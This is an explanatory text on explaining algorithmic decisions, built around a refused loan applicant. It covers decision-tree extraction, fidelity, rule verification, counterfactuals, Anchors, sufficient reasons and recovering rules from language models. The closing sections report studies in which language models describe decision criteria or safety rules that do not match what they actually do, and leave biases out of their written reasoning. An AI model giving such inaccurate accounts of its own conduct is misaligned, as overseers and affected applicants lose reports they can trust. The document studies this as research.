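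In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) build only the tree paths that at least one case in their data follows. They estimate that their program could convert a network with 10,000 hidden units in 3 to 30 minutes, using 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory, whereas an earlier exact method would need about 6 × 10⁴⁹ years. The tree gives the same output as the network for every case in the data. But if a new applicant's data switches the units on and off in a combination that no earlier case produced, the tree has no path for that person until someone goes back to the network and adds one.

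Monke and colleagues also say that the resulting trees are too complex to understand. The trees have many paths, and their questions are hard to interpret. In the two-unit example each question is about income or debts, but a trained unit usually weighs all the features at once, so a typical question is whether some sum like the earlier z is above zero. Monke and colleagues therefore use the tree to calculate how much each feature contributed, not as something for people to read. Units with a smoothly curved output have no definite "on" and "off", so a finite tree can only approximate a network that uses them.

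### What a fidelity figure hides

Since exact trees are too large, a reviewer will normally get a short approximation with a fidelity figure. Suppose a lender's model approves 90% of applicants. The rule "approve everyone" matches the model's decision in 90% of cases, so its fidelity is 90%, but it explains none of the refusals.

Even rules with 95% fidelity misdescribe 5,000 of 100,000 decisions. If the lender refused 10,000 people and all the errors concern them, the rules are wrong about half of the refusals. If all the errors concern people it approved, the rules are right about every refusal, yet fidelity is still 95%. Anyone who publishes a fidelity figure should therefore also give one for refusals alone, and preferably for smaller groups as well. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that a single set of rules for a whole model can smooth over differences between groups of cases,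 and recommends flagging the regions where the rules are unreliable. It also notes that raising fidelity often makes the rules longer and harder to read.

Extracted rules can match the model's decision about a person and still be wrong about what would change it. The three-question tree for Ana's lender might use her job, her income and her missed payments. Only the income fact holds for Ana, so the tree refuses her, as the lender did, and her case counts towards the tree's fidelity. But according to the tree, a permanent job would be enough to get her the loan. With that job, she would have only two of the five facts, and the lender would refuse her again.

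Fidelity also depends on which cases the analyst tests. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes agreement on a finite set of cases, which is all that most methods are designed to achieve, from agreement on every possible input. Different sets of rules can also match a model perfectly on the same test cases. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) compares two extraction methods for models that classify points in a network of connections. On one set of test data, both methods had a fidelity of 100%, one with six rules and the other with four.

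### Checking whether a rule holds

A lender might give a regulator a rule such as "if income is above €3,000 and there are no missed payments, then the model approves". The regulator could then try to check that it has no exceptions. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, defines a rule as holding for a network only if every possible input that meets the conditions leads to the stated output. He proved that checking this is computationally hard (co-NP-complete), both for ReLU networks and for simpler ones with yes/no inputs.

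The term comes from a classification of yes/no problems. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is in co-NP if every "no" answer has such a proof. Rule checking is in co-NP because one refused applicant with a high income and no missed payments proves the lender's rule false. If the rule is true, there may be no comparably short proof.

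A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. A co-NP-complete problem belongs to co-NP and is at least as hard as any other problem in that class. To show that rule checking is this hard, Wurm used 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of statements, such as "a or b or not c", can all be true together. He showed how to turn any 3-SAT problem into a network for which the rule "the output is always below 1" holds exactly when the problem has no solution. Anyone who could quickly check rules for every network could therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT problem.

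Wurm's result means that a checking method that is fast for every network and every rule would settle P versus NP, the open question of whether fast methods exist for all the problems in NP. A regulator should therefore not expect a software vendor to have such a method. Because the question is still open, the result does not prove that checking has to be slow.

Particular networks can still be easy to check. For Ana's lender, a regulator can try all 32 combinations of yes/no facts. With 30 facts, there are about a billion combinations, and trying them all takes 18 minutes at a million per second. With 60, it would take more than 36,000 years at that speed, so the regulator would need a cleverer method or some luck.

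Testing a sample takes much less work. If a regulator draws 3,000 applicants at random from those who meet the rule's conditions and finds no exceptions, it can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 such applicants is an exception. That may be good enough for supervising a bank, though it would not reassure an applicant who is an exception.

Reviewers may also care about monotonicity rules, under which a change in a certain direction never hurts. For example, an approved applicant would still be approved with a higher income and everything else the same. Wurm found that checking this kind of rule is co-NP-complete too.

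Wurm also defined two properties that a good set of rules should have as a whole. A set is consistent if some network could obey all of its rules at once, and exhaustive if the rules never leave more than one possible output for any input. The bank policy described earlier, with its one contradiction and three gaps, fails both tests. This is easy to see with only eight possible cases, but for rules about a network's numerical inputs and outputs, Wurm proved that testing for either property is co-NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in co-NP.

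His last theorem concerns finite sets of rules that give conditions on the inputs and a permitted range for the score. If the rules are consistent and exhaustive, only a ReLU network that gives everyone the same score can satisfy them. Whenever scores vary, someone could alter the network slightly without breaking any of the rules. The exact tree avoids this limit because its paths end in formulas. Ordinary if-then rules can still determine every yes/no decision that Ana's lender makes, but not the exact scores of a ReLU network that rates applicants differently. An applicant could therefore know the complete rule for refusals and still not know how close she came to approval.

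## Can the rule behind one person's decision be stated exactly?

Ana does not need rules for the lender's whole model. She wants to know about one refusal, and a rule about a single case can be short and exact even when nobody can summarise the model. Computer scientists offer four kinds of answer:

- A counterfactual explanation describes a similar case that would have received the other decision.
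- An Anchor is an if-then rule that nearly always gives the model's decision when its conditions hold.
- A sufficient reason is a smallest set of a person's features that fixes the decision whatever the other features are.
- A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of features whose change can reverse the decision.

A program can find the first two by running the model on altered cases. The guarantee in a sufficient reason takes a proof.

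### The nearest approved applicant

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed that companies explain a decision by describing a change that would have reversed it. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000. Such a statement describes only how the model responds. If a lender's model favoured Capricorns, the lender could truthfully tell an applicant that a birthday in early January would have secured the loan.

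To find a counterfactual, a program looks for an altered case x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where x is the real case, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered one, y′ is the score the person wanted, and d measures the distance between the two cases. The program raises the weight λ until the score is close enough to y′.

The answer depends heavily on how the program measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. The network predicted below-average grades for one student, who was recorded as black and had a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. Each of three distance measures gave a different account of what would have produced an average prediction.

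| How the program measured change | Grade average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| squared, in raw units | 5.3 | 28.9 | white |
| squared, relative to each feature's spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | white |
| absolute, relative to each feature's spread | 3.3 | 33.5 | white |

American grade averages normally stop at about 4, so the first account is useless. The third changes the fewest features, and Wachter and colleagues recommend the measure that produced it as a starting point. All three accounts change the student's race, so a reviewer can see that the prediction depended on it. The program had returned a race of −0.3 before the researchers restricted race to the two recorded values, and it produced these three answers only after that change.

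Because Ana's facts are yes/no, the obvious measure of distance is the number of facts that change. Six approved applicants are tied as nearest, each differing from her in two facts. If the lender tells her only that a permanent job and lower debts would have got her the loan, that is true but leaves out five other answers. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several counterfactuals, chosen partly by what each person can change.

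Their method also treats features as independent. They argue that this suits someone checking a file for mistakes, since one false entry does not make another false. It suits someone planning a second application less well, since a new job may well mean a new address.

In 2017 they argued that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation, and they offered counterfactuals as a way to help people anyway. The Court of Justice has since recognised such a right.

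### A rule that nearly always holds

A counterfactual tells Ana about one other applicant. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, wanted explanations that people could also apply to new cases. An Anchor is a set of conditions that are all true of the person and that satisfy

P(the model decides z as it decided x | z meets the conditions) ≥ τ,

where x is the person's case and z is a case drawn at random. The probability on the left is the rule's precision, and Ribeiro and colleagues set the required level τ at 95%. The share of all cases that meet the conditions is the rule's coverage. Their program starts with no conditions and adds one at a time, testing each candidate rule on sampled cases. It keeps the ten most precise candidates at each step, and of the rules that reach 95% it returns the one with the widest coverage.

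For a model made of 400 decision trees and trained on loans from the website Lending Club, one Anchor was "if the FICO score is at most 649, then bad loan". FICO is a common American credit score. For a model that predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested, one Anchor for "rearrested" listed being male, black and unmarried, having one to five earlier convictions, and having committed a crime that was not against property. A reviewer can see from this rule that race and sex are among the conditions.

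Ana's Anchor depends on who else applies, even if the lender's rule stays the same. Suppose that each of the five facts holds for half of all applicants, independently of the others. The lender refuses 69% of those without a permanent job, 88% of those who have also missed a payment, and 100% of those who have also moved within three years. At a 95% threshold, the Anchor must therefore include three of the facts Ana lacks. If each fact instead holds for only a fifth of applicants, the lender refuses 97% of those without a permanent job, so "if no permanent job, then refuse" is already an Anchor. This second Anchor would lead Ana to think that she was refused because she had no permanent job, but even with one she would have been one fact short.

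Anchors seem to help people predict what a model will do. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students saw some of a model's predictions about people's incomes, then guessed its output for new people or said "I don't know". Without explanations, 55% of their guesses were right. After one explanation from LIME, an earlier method that approximates the model near a case with a weighted sum, 68% were right, and after one Anchor, 100% were. Students with an Anchor guessed in only 43% of cases, compared with 89% for those with LIME, because they could see when the rule did not apply. After a second explanation, guesses were no longer more accurate with Anchors, with 87% right compared with 90% for LIME.

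The method works worst for borderline cases. For a man whom the model gave a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, the Anchor used nine of twelve possible conditions. Two Anchors with opposite outcomes can also apply to the same person.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that score each feature's importance, describes *Anchors* as a widely used baseline. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up *Anchors* by reusing rules found for earlier cases.

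### Four sufficient reasons for one refusal

A sufficient reason is like an Anchor with no exceptions allowed. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, define it as a set S of features such that

f(x_S ; z_rest) = f(x) for every possible z.

Here the features in S keep the person's own values, and all the other features take their values from some other case z. The decision stays the same whatever values the other features take. Some researchers call this an "abductive explanation".

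If Ana's job, missed payment and address stay as they are, she can have at most two facts in her favour, her income and low debts, and the lender would refuse her. The same is true of any three of the four facts she lacks, so her refusal has four sufficient reasons. Two of the missing facts are not enough to guarantee refusal, because the other three facts could all hold. None of the four reasons includes her income.

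Each sufficient reason is also an if-then rule that holds for every applicant, as long as the lender keeps the same model. An example is "If no permanent job, a missed payment and less than three years at the address, then refuse." Together, Ana's four rules cover 10 of the 16 combinations of facts that end in refusal.

A contrastive explanation is a set S of features that can reverse the decision when only those features change, meaning that at least one z makes f(z_S ; x_rest) differ from f(x). Ana lacks four facts and needs any two of them to be approved, so she has six contrastive explanations, each a pair of facts that separates her from one of the six nearest approved applicants. Bassan, Huang and Katz note that contrastive and counterfactual explanations coincide when distance is the number of features changed. In *Why this and not that?* (2025), Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues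 extend the idea to any question of the form "Why P but not Q?" and compare the causes of the two outcomes directly.

| Sufficient reasons for Ana's refusal | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|
| job, payment, address | job and payment |
| job, payment, debts | job and address |
| job, address, debts | job and debts |
| payment, address, debts | payment and address |
| | payment and debts |
| | address and debts |

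Every entry on the left shares at least one fact with every entry on the right. With only four facts in total, a set of three and a set of two must overlap. But in any model, a sufficient reason and a contrastive explanation for the same decision must share a feature. If they didn't, someone could reverse the decision by changing the features in the contrastive explanation while leaving those in the sufficient reason unchanged, which is impossible because the features in the sufficient reason guarantee the decision.

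Conversely, if a set of features overlaps with every contrastive explanation, no contrastive explanation lies entirely outside it. Changing the other features therefore cannot reverse the decision, so the set is sufficient. A hitting set is a set that overlaps with every member of a collection. Sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) established this for learned models, and *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) traces it to older work on diagnosing faults in machines. This result lets a program with a complete list of either kind work out the other without consulting the model again.

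A request for "the" reason for Ana's refusal may therefore have no single answer, because no fact is in all four of her sufficient reasons. The lender could cite job, missed payment and address to Ana, and missed payment, address and debts to someone with identical facts, and both explanations would be exact. Her neighbour, by contrast, has two of the five facts and would get the loan with any one of the other three, so the neighbour's only sufficient reason for refusal is the lack of all three. Only someone who has worked out all the sufficient reasons can tell whether there are others, and a lender that has given one has little incentive to look for more.

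### Freeing one feature at a time

The standard way to find a sufficient reason is the deletion algorithm. It starts with all of the person's features fixed, which guarantees the decision, and then tries to release them one by one. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient who sneezes, has a headache, weighs 70 kilograms and is 40 years old. If the network diagnoses flu whatever the patient's weight and age, the sneezing and headache are a sufficient reason.

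For Ana, the algorithm takes five steps:

1. Free the job. With a permanent job she would have two facts, so the lender would still refuse her, and the job stays free.
2. Free the income as well. At most two facts could hold, so it stays free too.
3. Free the missed payment. Job, income and payment could now all be in her favour, and the lender would approve her. The algorithm fixes the missed payment again.
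4. Free the address. The same thing happens, so the algorithm fixes it again.
5. Free the debts, with the same result.

The missed payment, the address and the debts remain fixed. If the algorithm had tested the debts first, it would have ended with the job, the missed payment and the address. Whoever chooses the order therefore influences which reason the algorithm produces. A lender that prefers not to mention addresses can test the address first, and the explanation will omit it unless changing the address alone could reverse the decision.

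The order in which the algorithm frees the facts can also affect the length of its answer. Suppose an applicant with all five facts applies to the version of the lender that counts a permanent job double. If the algorithm frees the job first, it returns three other facts as the reason for approval. If it frees the job last, it returns the job and one other fact. The algorithm guarantees that no fact in its answer is superfluous, but a shorter answer may exist.

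With five yes/no facts, anyone can check each step by hand. For a neural network, the algorithm uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of constraints. The constraints describe the network and the fixed features and require a different decision. If the solver finds such a case, the feature being tested has to stay fixed. If it proves that no such case exists, the algorithm can drop the feature from the rule.

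Gomes and colleagues avoid many of these searches by using simple arithmetic to work out, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value each unit could take. In their example, letting one input vary gives a range of 1.1 to 1.7 for the winning outcome's score and 0.4 to 1.0 for the other score. The ranges do not overlap, so the decision cannot change and the program does not need the solver. Letting a different input vary gives ranges of 0.2 to 1.0 and −0.3 to 0.5. These overlap, but they may be wider than the values the network can produce, so the program still needs the solver to determine whether the decision can change.

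### Trees are easier than networks, mostly

The search is harder for some models, and for some definitions of "smallest", than for others. Bassan, Huang and Katz summarise results that Barceló and colleagues published in 2020, along with later ones.

| What to find | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| a sufficient reason with no superfluous feature | polynomial time | one query per feature, each potentially hard |
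| the sufficient reason with the fewest features | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
| the contrastive explanation with the fewest features | polynomial time | NP-hard |

"Polynomial time" is what "fast" meant in the earlier account of NP, and nobody knows a method that fast for any NP-hard problem.

With a tree, a program can easily check whether a given set of features is sufficient by looking for a path that agrees with the fixed features and ends in the other decision. But there are 2ⁿ sets of n features, and nobody knows a quick way to find the smallest sufficient one. With a network, checking even one set is hard, and the search has to determine whether there is a small set such that, for every way of filling in the other features, the decision stays the same. Problems of this "is there … such that for every" form make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, which most computer scientists believe contains problems harder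 than any in NP.

Contrastive explanations are much easier to get from a tree. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that a program can list all of them in polynomial time. For each path that ends in the other decision, the program lists the conditions the person fails. It then discards any list that contains a shorter one. The 19-question tree for Ana's lender has ten paths to approval. Six of them give her six pairs. The other four would also require an income of €2,000 or less, and their lists are discarded because each contains one of the pairs.

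### From wine samples to photographs

Exact sufficient reasons are already practical to compute for small networks and ordinary tables of data. Gomes and colleagues timed the deletion algorithm on a laptop. For a network that classified wines by 13 features, an explanation took about a quarter of a second. For sonar readings with 60 features and a network of eight layers, their shortcuts cut the average time from nearly 8 seconds to under 3. For images of digits with 64 features, they cut it from 19 seconds to 2. These explanations fully meet the definition of a sufficient reason, because they hold whatever values the other features take within their permitted ranges. A lender with a small network and a few dozen features could give every refused applicant an exact reason with very little computation.

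Larger networks take much longer. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the algorithm by working on a simplified copy of the network. The copy merges units that behave alike and outputs a range guaranteed to contain the original's output. Any set of features that fixes the decision in the copy therefore also fixes it in the original. If a set does not fix the decision in the copy, the program runs the counterexample through the original network. If the original's decision also changes, the feature being tested has to stay fixed. Otherwise, the copy was too crude, so the program splits some of the merged units and tries again.

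This reduced the average time per image from 208 to 122 seconds for handwritten digits, from 1,838 to 1,181 seconds for small colour photographs, and from 23,504 to 10,235 seconds (still nearly three hours) for traffic signs. With time limits of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds respectively, the explanations averaged 204 of 784 pixels for digits, 308 of 1,024 for photographs and 231 of 1,024 for signs.

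Bassan, Elboher and colleagues also found that Anchors were sufficient for 25% of the digit images, 3% of the photographs and 17% of the traffic signs. Anchors are not guaranteed to be sufficient, and each took about a second or less to compute. But a reviewer who reads an Anchor as a strict rule will usually be wrong about images like these.

Testing features one at a time is slow, but a program cannot test them separately and then free all those that pass. Changing only Ana's job or only her address doesn't alter the decision, but changing both gets her the loan. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) solves this by calculating an upper limit on how far each feature could push the scores towards another outcome. If the limits for a batch of features add up to less than the current margin, the program can safely free the whole batch. Each of Ana's missing facts is worth one point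 and she is two points short, so the program could free one of them but not two. After each batch, FAME recalculates the limits and tries again.

Boumazouza and colleagues compared it with VERIX+, a leading program that relies on an exact solver.

| Network | Features in explanation, VERIX+ | Time, VERIX+ | Features in explanation, FAME | Time, FAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| digits, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 s | 225 | 8.8 s |
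| digits, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 s | 122 | 5.6 s |
| traffic signs, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 s | 333 | 5.3 s |
| traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 s | 322 | 7.4 s |

FAME's explanations are often shorter than those of VERIX+, even though VERIX+ proves that every feature in its explanations is needed and FAME by itself does not. This is possible because an explanation can need all of its features and still be longer than another one. These networks are also small; the first has only two hidden layers of ten units.

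The largest model Boumazouza and colleagues tried was ResNet-2B, a compact version of a common design for recognising images. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on it, but FAME finished in about 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor. A single round freed 5 or 6 of the 1,024 pixels on average, and repeated rounds freed 476. They report that the full procedure freed an average of 241 pixels over the whole set of images, which leaves about 783 in the explanation. The explanation is sound because those pixels fix the decision, but nobody has proved that all of them are necessary.

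### Guarantees that cover too little or too much

The image results cover only small changes to each free pixel. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues let each one vary by at most 0.01 for digits and signs and 0.001 for photographs, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. Boumazouza and colleagues allowed 2/255 for the ResNet. These limits suit the research they come from, which tests whether tiny disturbances can make a network misclassify an input, but they make little sense for loans. If a program coded Ana's facts as 0 and 1 and let each vary by 0.01, no fact could change, and the empty set would count as a sufficient reason for her refusal. Boumazouza and colleagues describe how FAME can let such features range over all their permitted values, but their experiments are all on images.

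When features can take any value, the guarantee has the opposite fault, because it also covers people who cannot exist. Suppose all the permanent jobs in Ana's town are at a factory that opened two years ago and hired only newcomers. Then no applicant can have both a permanent job and three years at the same address. Among applicants who could exist, a missed payment and high debts are enough to ensure refusal, because at most two of the other three facts can hold. The standard definition still adds a third fact to rule out an applicant who cannot exist. It also implies that Ana would have got the loan with a permanent job and a longer stay at her address, although nobody in the town could have both.

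A program can leave out such people if someone first lists the impossible combinations. Gorji and Rubin studied sufficient reasons under constraints of this kind in a 2022 paper that Gomes and colleagues cite. But the guarantee then depends on the list. If the factory hires one local, the rule may be wrong about that person. For data in a table, the Anchors program instead fixes the rule's conditions and takes the remaining features together from a real record, so most of the sampled people are plausible. The sample may still miss rare but real applicants, who often have the most reason to ask for an explanation.

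### Reasons with too many facts

An exact reason can also be too long to use. When the lender requires 11 of 20 facts and an applicant has five, the refusal has 3,003 sufficient reasons of ten facts each and 5,005 contrastive explanations of six facts each. Under the odd-number rule from earlier, the only sufficient reason is all 20 facts, so the explanation just repeats the applicant's whole form. An explanation of 204 pixels is easier to use than one of 204 facts about a borrower, because a person can see the pixels all at once as a picture.

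Critics of exact reasons therefore propose that the chosen features need only determine the decision with a probability of, say, 95%, which is the idea behind Anchors. These relaxed reasons are often shorter, but Bassan, Huang and Katz point out that they can be harder to find. For decision trees, finding a relaxed reason with no superfluous feature is NP-hard, while finding an exact one takes polynomial time.

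Fixing one more feature can lower the probability of the same decision. If each fact holds for half of all applicants, the lender refuses 50% of them. Fixing Ana's income, the one fact in her favour, lowers that figure to 31%. With an exact guarantee, once a set of features guarantees the decision, fixing more features never undoes it. The deletion algorithm relies on that property. Without it, the algorithm can stop at a set from which no single feature can be removed, even though removing two at once would leave a shorter reason that still meets the 95% standard.

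## Can the rules be recovered when a language model decides?

Ana's lender had no field for illness, so her operation could not count as an exception. A language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict which words come next, could take the operation into account if she described it in a letter. It can process whatever an applicant writes, but the methods described so far need a fixed list of features. For words from Ana's letter to form a sufficient reason, they would have to guarantee the refusal whatever else the letter contained, including news of a permanent job.

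A reviewer may meet a language model in three situations:

- The model makes the decision, and someone tries to recover its rule.
- The model makes the decision, and someone asks it to report its own criteria.
- A conventional program decides by written rules, and a language model writes the explanation.

A recovered rule may not match the model's decisions, and the criteria the model reports may not be the ones it used. Even a true explanation of written rules can be useless to the person who receives it.

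### Reading a rule from internal states

Companies often adapt a general language model to one task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of that task. If the task is to classify texts, the result is a program that answers yes or no without giving a reason. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, recover a rule from such a classifier in five steps:

1. They run the classifier on one or two thousand texts and record its answers, right or wrong.
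2. For each word of a text, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, its internal state. J-Miner translates each state in the later layers into the three vocabulary words that it pushes the model's output towards most strongly.
3. Each of these words becomes a yes/no variable. The variable "cash" is on if "cash" was among the top three anywhere in the text. J-Miner leaves out words such as "spam" that would simply name the answer.
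4. J-Miner ranks the variables by how differently they behave in the two groups of texts, and keeps the best few. The measure is Δ = |P(on | classifier answers yes) − P(on | classifier answers no)|. If "cash" is on in 80% of the messages classified as spam and 10% of the others, Δ is 0.7. When the two answers are equally common, the best rule using that variable alone matches the classifier with probability 1/2 + Δ/2, which here is 85%.
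5. J-Miner fits one rule to the classifier's answers and applies it to every text. The rule can be a weighted sum with a pass mark, like the lender's, though here a variable can also count against a yes. It can also be a short combination of "and", "or" and "not" with at most five conditions.

Gao and colleagues tested the weighted rules on new texts in six yes/no tasks, such as spotting spam, toxic comments and sarcastic headlines. Average fidelity was 76.7% for rules with one variable and 88.8% for rules with 16. With 16 variables, fidelity ranged from 98.3% for spam to 75.0% for sarcasm. Always giving the more common answer in the sarcasm task would have scored 54.8%.

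Nobody has shown that loan or benefit decisions would be as easy to compress as spam decisions. The classifiers were also small. The main one has 0.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the largest Gao and colleagues tried has about four billion.

Fidelity was much lower on the classifiers' errors, where a reviewer would need it most. The classifiers got 281 of the test cases wrong, and the 16-variable rules gave the same wrong answer in only 66.2% of them. In the other third, the rules gave the right answer, which hid the classifiers' mistake.

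When Gao and colleagues kept the variables but fitted the weights to the correct answers instead of the classifier's answers, the rules still reproduced 63.7% of the classifier's mistakes. This suggests that most of the shared mistakes come from misleading evidence in the variables, and that fitting the weights to the classifier adds little information about its errors.

### Variables with misleading names

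A variable's name labels an internal event, so a variable can be on even when its word is not in the text. In the test sentence "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the variables "bad", "worse" and "amazing" were all on, although only "bad" appears in the sentence. "Amazing" came from the internal state at "soooo" and counted towards a positive verdict, but the other two outweighed it. Across the six tasks, when a variable was on, its word appeared in the text only 9.8% of the time. A condition such as "not bad" means only that J-Miner did not detect the event called "bad".

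Suppose a lender used this method and found the condition "gambling" in its rule. Some passage in Ana's letter, perhaps about a holiday in Monaco, had produced an internal state that J-Miner translates as "gambling", although the letter never mentions gambling. Ana could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the lender had mixed up her file. Unlike the earlier feature z, which looked obscure, this condition looks like an accusation she can answer, but it would still be met even if she gave evidence that she had never placed a bet.

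J-Miner can show her which passage produced the event, which is more useful than the name. Gao and colleagues checked whether such passages matter by deleting them. In one comment classified as toxic, the variable "hate" came from the words "dark" and "shameless". With those two words deleted, the classifier no longer classified the comment as toxic, while deleting "won" and "best" left the result unchanged. Across the six tasks, deleting the passages J-Miner identified moved the classifier's score in the predicted direction more often than random deletions did, by an average of 12 percentage points. A deletion can switch several variables at once, so the test does not prove that any single variable caused the decision.

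A rule can reach higher fidelity to a classifier's decisions even when its variables describe the classifier's internal states less accurately. Gao and colleagues trained a small separate program to predict from the text which of the 16 variables were on, then applied the same rule to those predictions. The program got an average of 3.7 variables wrong, yet fidelity rose from 88.8% to 91.1%. When they also trained the program on the classifier's decisions, it got 4.2 variables wrong and fidelity reached 93.3%.

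### The same facts in different words

A rule whose conditions are all facts about a case must treat two descriptions of the same facts alike, but language models do not always do so. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had two language models rewrite American consumers' complaints about financial companies, with each complaint rewritten in 36 styles. The styles were meant to suggest writers who differed in age, education, social standing and location, and the models were told to keep every fact. Three AI systems then decided whether each version deserved money, some other remedy or nothing.

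On 1,000 complaints held out for the final test, two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. With GPT-5-mini, the least consistent system, 23% of complaints received money when written in some styles but not in others.

Complaints written in styles suggesting older or better-educated writers received money slightly more often on average, but no gap between groups exceeded half a percentage point. An audit that compared only group averages would therefore have missed most of the inconsistency.

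Strengthening or weakening the facts of a complaint shifted the decisions 49 to 387 times as much as the largest difference between styles. Some rewrites changed a fact by accident. Two other language models checked a sample, and one found changes that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of rewrites, the other in 11.7%. But leaving out every rewrite that either model flagged reduced GPT-4o-mini's disagreements by only about 6%.

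These figures limit how well any rule about facts can describe such a system. Whenever two versions with the same facts get different decisions, the rule is wrong about one of them. For GPT-5-mini, which decided 6.3% of pairs differently, any rule about facts would misdescribe at least 3% of decisions. A reviewer could add conditions about politeness or grammar, but Priest's analysis of one of the systems traced only about 2% of the variation between versions to the writer's apparent background. Most of the rest depended on which model had rewritten the text and how it happened to phrase that version, which could not be turned into a useful rule.

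The model's own written reasoning may not mention such influences either. *Biases in the Blind Spot*, a 2026 study of hiring, loan and admissions decisions, searched for factors that changed models' decisions but were missing from their reasoning. It found that five models treated job applicants with Black-sounding names differently without mentioning it.

### Asking a model for its criteria

A language model's plausible description of its own criteria is weak evidence that it used them. If a model is asked how it evaluates loan applications, its answer will probably include income whether or not income affected its decisions, because people who write about loans usually mention it.

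Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this problem by giving models preferences that nobody could guess. They made up 100 decision-makers, including a Macbeth who is shopping for a flat, and drew five random weights between −100 and 100 for each. Macbeth might put a large negative weight on high ceilings. He chooses whichever flat has the higher total

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅a₅,

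where the a's are features such as floor area and ceiling height, measured on a common scale.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. Each model then made 50 new choices per character, 5,000 in all, from which the researchers estimated the weights it was actually using. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it weighed each feature. It could not see its earlier choices and so could not infer the answer from them.

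| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| weights set by the researchers and weights used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| weights used and weights reported | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| the same, after training in accurate reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| weights used and the guesses of a model without the fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The figures are correlations, where 1 means the two sets of weights rise and fall exactly in step and 0 means they are unrelated. The guesses in the last row show that common sense could not have produced the reports. But a correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the real weights. Training raised that to about 55% for characters whose weights the researchers had not used as examples of accurate reporting.

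The training also helped with preferences that nobody had instilled. For 100 new characters, whom the models knew only from general knowledge, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. For comparison, Plunkett and colleagues report that the highest correlation yet found in people is about 0.80.

They do not conclude that the models introspect, because learning to choose like Macbeth may also have taught a model to describe Macbeth's preferences without inspecting how it chooses. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) credit the study with strong controls but repeat this caution in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, a sceptical review with its own experiments. The difference could matter to an applicant, because a stored description might give the model's usual weights correctly but miss whatever was unusual about her case.

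A model can also follow a rule closely before it can report that rule accurately. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on an open model with 32 billion parameters and tested it at several points in its training. At an early point, the weights it used in its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights but at only 0.25 with the weights it reported. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Chomsky's idea that speakers follow rules they cannot state fits the early model rather well. Someone who looked only at that model's choices could not have known that its reports were poor.

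Atkinson and colleagues then looked for internal differences between the models that reported their learned preferences accurately and those that did not. In the accurate models, the preferences affected both choices and reports most strongly at layer 38 of 64. In the inaccurate models, reports still depended most on layer 38, but choices depended most on layer 49, so the two tasks apparently drew on different information. A measure of the overlap between the information used for choices and for reports averaged 0.34 for the 32 accurate models and 0.08 for the 32 inaccurate ones. An auditor with full access to a model might one day use such a test to decide whether to believe its reports, but so far it has worked only on invented preferences in fine-tuned models.

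*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, also from 2026, found a similar gap without access to a model's internals. The models' past choices predicted their new ones well, but the features the models named as important only partly matched those that drove the choices. A lender that has estimated the weights from its model's choices already has a better account of how the model decides than the model's own report. The report can still help by naming a feature that the lender had not thought to test.

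### Safety rules that models state and break

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a model can describe its policy on such requests as an if-then rule. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models for their rules on 45 kinds of request and used separate conversations to test whether they followed them. The study collected 47,496 responses in all.

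| Model | Responses consistent with its stated rules | Kinds of request with no testable rule |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80% | 13 of 45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 55% | none |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29% | none |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25% | none |

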